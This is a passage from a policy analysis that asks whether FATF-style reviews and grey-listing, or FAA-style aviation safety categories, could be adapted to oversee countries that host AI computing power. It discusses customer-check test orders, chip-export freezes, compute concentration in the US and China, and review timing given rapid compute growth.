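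In a scheme with ten duties and four outcomes, two of the FATF's referral tests would scale down to four weak legal ratings or three low outcomes. Belmora would meet the first test and Ardia the second, so both would come under review, even though Ardia is a much more dangerous host. Belmora could probably fix its problem during the observation year with one act of parliament. Ardia would have to hire and train inspectors, and would be more likely to be listed.

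These outcomes are easier to measure than money laundering, but the numbers are less exact than they look. With 50 test orders, the 95 percent interval around Belmora's 82 percent runs from about 71 to 93 percent, which is wider than the range for a "substantial" grade. Halving the width of that interval would take about 200 orders. Counts of suspicious orders are also ambiguous. Ardia may have more of them because it attracts worse customers or because its law requires providers to report them.

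### Who would act on a listing

When banks avoid a listed country, they do so mainly because they fear a fine. None of the firms that deal with a data centre is in quite the same position. There seems to be no direct evidence on how these firms would react to a listing, so their likely behaviour has to be inferred from their incentives.

Chip makers could do the most harm to a listed host. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says fewer than 20 plants are needed to make them. A scheme would therefore have to bind only a handful of suppliers, while grey-listing relies on thousands of banks. But a chip maker earns money on every sale and loses little if someone later rents the chips under a false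 name. It would probably keep selling to a listed country until export law made the sale risky.

Large cloud firms are like correspondent banks, because smaller firms rent computing power from them and resell it. They could refuse resellers from listed countries, and probably would if regulators fined them for what the resellers' customers did. Some resellers would then hide where they are based. FATF's *Virtual Assets* (2026) describes offshore crypto exchanges that open accounts at licensed exchanges by posing as retail customers. Other offshore exchanges attract customers with weaker identity checks and lower prices, so a listing might help a lax compute provider find customers.

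Lenders care mainly about whether a data centre can repay its debt. A warning about customer checks would not worry them much unless the listing also stopped the data centre from buying new chips, since its old ones would gradually become uncompetitive. If lenders then raised the interest rate by one percentage point, a $1 billion loan would cost an extra $10 million a year. They are unlikely to impose such a penalty without a chip restriction or something similar already in place. Development banks are an exception, since they could make good oversight a condition of their loans, as the IMF did with Pakistan's removal from the grey list. Heim and colleagues also suggest working with global and regional banks to link participation to funding.

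Insurers have less reason to react. They pay when a data centre burns down or stops working, and neither becomes much more likely when a customer gives a false name. If the customer uses the chips to attack a hospital, the hospital bears the loss unless a court holds the provider liable. Strong liability laws could change this, but each host country would have to pass them, and the worst hosts would be the least likely to do so.

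That leaves the governments that license chip exports. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that the American government kept its legal powers when it rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. In 2026 the government also applied export controls to models themselves, requiring the AI developer Anthropic to get a licence before transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. Foreign customers regained access to the more widely used model on 1 July, with tighter guardrails.

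Refusing an export licence is a much stronger penalty than banks' caution toward a listed country, but it also lets one government punish others for its own reasons. A common list would restrain that power only if the licensing governments tied their decisions to it. They could presume approval for hosts off the list and refuse large new orders from hosts on it. The proposed agreement on superintelligence would similarly allow chip sales only to member countries, with a presumption of approval, and could also bar non-members from renting chips in member countries.

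Heim and colleagues warn that making access to chips conditional on oversight could badly hurt the American chip industry, and that it works only while the United States and its partners lead in chip manufacturing. A listed host that could buy good enough chips from China would have much less to fear.

### What aviation does differently

Aviation already combines international audits with national penalties. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency founded by treaty, sets safety standards and audits how well governments oversee their airlines. Individual governments decide what happens to airlines from countries that fall short.

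When a foreign airline applies for a US permit, the Department of Transportation first asks the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to evaluate the authority that supervises the airline at home (FAA). According to FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, inspectors rate the country, not the airline. They check eight elements of its oversight, including its aviation law, staff training, surveillance of airlines and how it resolves safety problems. A compute reviewer would check similar things.

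The FAA puts countries that meet the ICAO standards in Category 1 and those that don't in Category 2. Under its *IASA Results Definitions*, airlines from a Category 2 country that already fly to the United States can continue at their current level under closer surveillance, but they can't expand or change their services. Those that don't yet fly there can't start. Either group can get around the restriction by leasing aircraft and crew from a properly supervised airline.

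The FAA downgraded Costa Rica in 2019, after 23 years in Category 1. Flight Safety Foundation reported that Costa Rican airlines could keep their existing services to the United States but not open new ones.

A similar freeze would probably suit compute better than the uncertain reaction that follows a grey-listing. A listed host could keep using its existing chips but not import more, unless a provider from a well-supervised country owned and ran the new data centre. American chip rules already make a comparable exception for American-owned data centres in Malaysia. Existing customers, most of them presumably lawful, would keep their service.

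The freeze would still hurt a host by stopping it from adding chips. If the world's computing power doubled every nine months, the host's share would halve in the same time and fall to a sixteenth of its original size in three years. A government that had spent heavily on power lines and land for data centres would have good reason to fix its supervision.

Compute differs from aviation in a few ways that limit the comparison. An airline has to land in the country that restricts it, but a customer can rent chips from another country. Chips can be physically checked only at delivery, and by then a host may already have enough to cause trouble. Crashes also expose bad aviation oversight, whereas a host may never learn that a customer trained a dangerous model. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) discusses ICAO and its maritime counterpart and concludes that AI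 governance cannot simply replicate existing institutions.

### Where the computing power is

Reviews are practical only if a manageable number of countries host most of the world's computing power, which seems to be the case. In a 2025 study of AI supercomputers, Pilz and colleagues put about 75 percent of the computing power in their data in the United States and 15 percent in China. The nine largest cloud and data-centre companies that Heim and colleagues name are all American or Chinese.

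Any review body would first have to count the chips, because existing data are far from complete. According to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI*, the databases kept by Epoch AI, a research group, cover an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's total compute. Chinese owners probably disclose less than American ones, so China's real share may be higher than the data show.

If the shares are roughly right, a scheme without either the United States or China would cover only a tenth of total computing power. One that included the United States but not China would cover about 85 percent. These proportions matter most for very large training runs, which need one or more huge sites. A customer who wants only a few hundred chips could find them in almost any host country, so even a scheme covering 99 percent of computing power could leave that customer a provider outside it.

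### Whether the United States and China would accept review

Both countries accept FATF reviews, but neither government seems to have offered to let foreign experts review its oversight of compute.

Admitting compute assessors would be a bigger concession for a country than admitting FATF assessors. FATF assessors learn how a country polices its banks, while compute assessors might learn how many advanced chips it has and who uses them. Heim and colleagues give China and the United States each a reason to distrust the other. A 2017 Chinese law requires citizens and companies to help with intelligence work when told to. In 2022 the American government used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts.

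Both governments have shown some signs of cooperation. They signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety at a British summit in 2023 and later agreed to work together on AI risks. But signing a declaration is a much smaller commitment than letting a rival inspect a supervisor's files.

The United States might also dislike the result. China's rule on identifying cloud customers is broader than the American one, so China could easily come out ahead in the first ratings of each country's laws. American officials would have to change their rules, accept a poor rating or negotiate a weaker standard at the start.

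A limited version might be possible. Each country could open only its commercial providers to review, exclude military and intelligence sites, and remove customers' names from the files. Experts from countries that both the United States and China trust could make the visits. This would leave out much important computing power, including much of what AI developers run for themselves, but it would test whether providers check customers they don't already know. Even this looks unlikely while American chip rules mainly target Chinese companies.

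### Eight doublings in one cycle

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles about every nine months. The FATF's current cycle is six years, or 72 months, so it would contain eight doublings:

2^(72/9) = 2⁸ = 256

If the trend held, the chips sold in the last quarter of a cycle would have about 256 times the total computing power of those sold in a quarter at the start. The same formula gives the growth in sales over shorter parts of the FATF's process.

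| Period | Months | Growth in quarterly chip sales |
|---|---|---|
| From an evaluation to a grey-listing, for the four countries added in 2026 | 17–20 | About 4 to 5 times |
| Median stay for the countries that left the grey list in 2026 | 28 | About 9 times |
| South Africa, from evaluation to removal | 52 | About 55 times |
| One evaluation cycle | 72 | 256 times |

The estimate covers only new capacity, although the total in use would eventually grow about as fast if sales kept up this pace. They may not, since growth has slowed from roughly sixfold a year in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales instead doubled every 18 months, they would double four times in a cycle, a 16-fold increase.

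Growth can make a country's rating out of date, though it does not always do so. Ardia would still be a bad host after two more doublings if it had not hired any inspectors. But if Belmora's providers built ten new data centres, its telecoms regulator could be overwhelmed, and its rating would not show this for years. A country with hardly any chips at the start of a cycle could also become a major host before its first review. According to Epoch AI, the largest single site had the computing power of 80,000 H100 chips in August 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025.

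Aviation's review timetable suits this problem better. At least once a year, and whenever it gets new safety information, the FAA analyses the risk of each country it has rated, according to Cozen O'Connor's *FAA Modifies International Aviation Safety Assessment Program*. It does not assess a new country until one of that country's airlines applies to fly to the United States. A compute scheme could start a review when a host first applied for a large shipment of chips, then check every year whether its supervisors were keeping up. Sales would still grow about 2.5 times between checks, but reviewers would examine a new host before most of its chips arrived.

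### Reviewing the largest hosts first

The FATF is about to try something similar with crypto-assets, another industry that moves quickly across borders. At its October 2026 meeting, it decided to review the jurisdictions with the most significant crypto activity. It will publish the first results in June 2027 and more in October, according to 品傳媒's *FATF啟動虛擬資產重點審查 2027年6月起公布結果、灰名單減至18國* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. The FATF plans to choose the jurisdictions by objective criteria, which it has not published, and to follow up faster than usual and provide training. The first results are due about eight months after the decision, while preparation for a full mutual evaluation starts 18 months before the Plenary.

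The criteria could be modelled on those for a table that the FATF has updated each year since 2024. The table includes every FATF member and other jurisdictions that have more than 0.25 percent of global crypto trading or are among the top 30 for ownership and adoption. The number of non-members in the table has grown from 20 to 31. In July 2026 the FATF said the jurisdictions in the table accounted for about 97 percent of the world market.

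The table is based on what governments report about themselves, so it can't replace a review. Belgium, for example, reports that it requires crypto firms to register or get a licence, but it was rated non-compliant in 2025. Belgium may have acted since the assessors visited, but the table doesn't show whether the new rules work.

A compute scheme could review every country that hosts more than 0.25 percent of the world's advanced computing power. For illustration, if the world total were equivalent to 20 million H100s, the threshold would be 50,000. One large data center campus would put a country over the threshold, which would rise as the industry grew.

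This order would make the scheme fairer than the FATF's in one respect. Assessors would start with the United States and China and leave most poor countries alone, because poor countries host few advanced chips. But the scheme should select countries only by the advanced chips they host. Bangladesh and Ethiopia report that they prohibit crypto, but the FATF's crypto table includes them, probably because many people there use it anyway. A similar test for compute could bring in countries that use a lot of AI but have no data centres to supervise.

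The penalties would still be unequal. A freeze on chip exports would badly hurt Malaysia, which has to import its advanced chips, but not the United States, which controls much of the supply. The country with the most influence would also be the safest from punishment, as the United States is in the FATF system because of the dollar. Giving large hosts like Malaysia a full vote on the standard and the list would reduce complaints about who writes the rules, but it would not make the penalties more equal.

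Crypto also shows how slowly governments can act even when a standard exists. The FATF extended its rules to the industry in 2018 and was still reporting inconsistent implementation eight years later. The weakest area is decentralised finance, in which software carries out trades and there may be no obvious company in charge. Of the 142 jurisdictions that answered the FATF's 2026 survey, only four had required any decentralised finance services to get a licence or register, and two had licensed or registered one.

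### The case for reviews and the case for a list

Reviews would be useful even without a list. They would show which hosts inspect their providers, introduce regulators to their foreign counterparts, and give a minister with a weak agency a reason to ask for more staff. The workload would also be manageable. Reviewing ten hosts every two years would mean five reports a year, fewer than the FATF produces.

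The main argument for adding a list is that the FATF has succeeded in getting governments to change their laws. If the evidence on terrorist-financing laws is a guide, a threat to a host's chip supply could lead it to adopt new rules on customer checks within a few years. Without some penalty, a host that profits from careless providers has little reason to improve.

Governments may not want the same rules for compute providers. Heim and colleagues observe that most states have strong reasons to fight organised crime, while some doubt that advanced AI is dangerous. Those states could use light rules to attract data centres, much as Ireland used low taxes to attract multinational companies. India, Japan and the United Kingdom are exploring ways to build more of their own computing power, which could make them less interested in common rules.

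A wrongly listed host could also lose investment it needs, and its universities and hospitals might have to rent more expensive chips abroad. A good rating could mislead regulators elsewhere into trusting providers that had only learned what assessors look for. The FATF has not shown that better ratings are associated with less crime, so a compute scheme would have to test whether better-rated hosts are harder for dangerous customers to use.

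Reviews are therefore easier to justify than a list, at least at first. The major hosts could agree on a short standard and complete one round of reviews with published ratings but no penalties. Assessors could repeat the test orders a year or two later. If providers in the badly rated countries still accepted most of the false identities, the members would have a good reason to add a freeze on new chips, and some evidence about which hosts deserved it.
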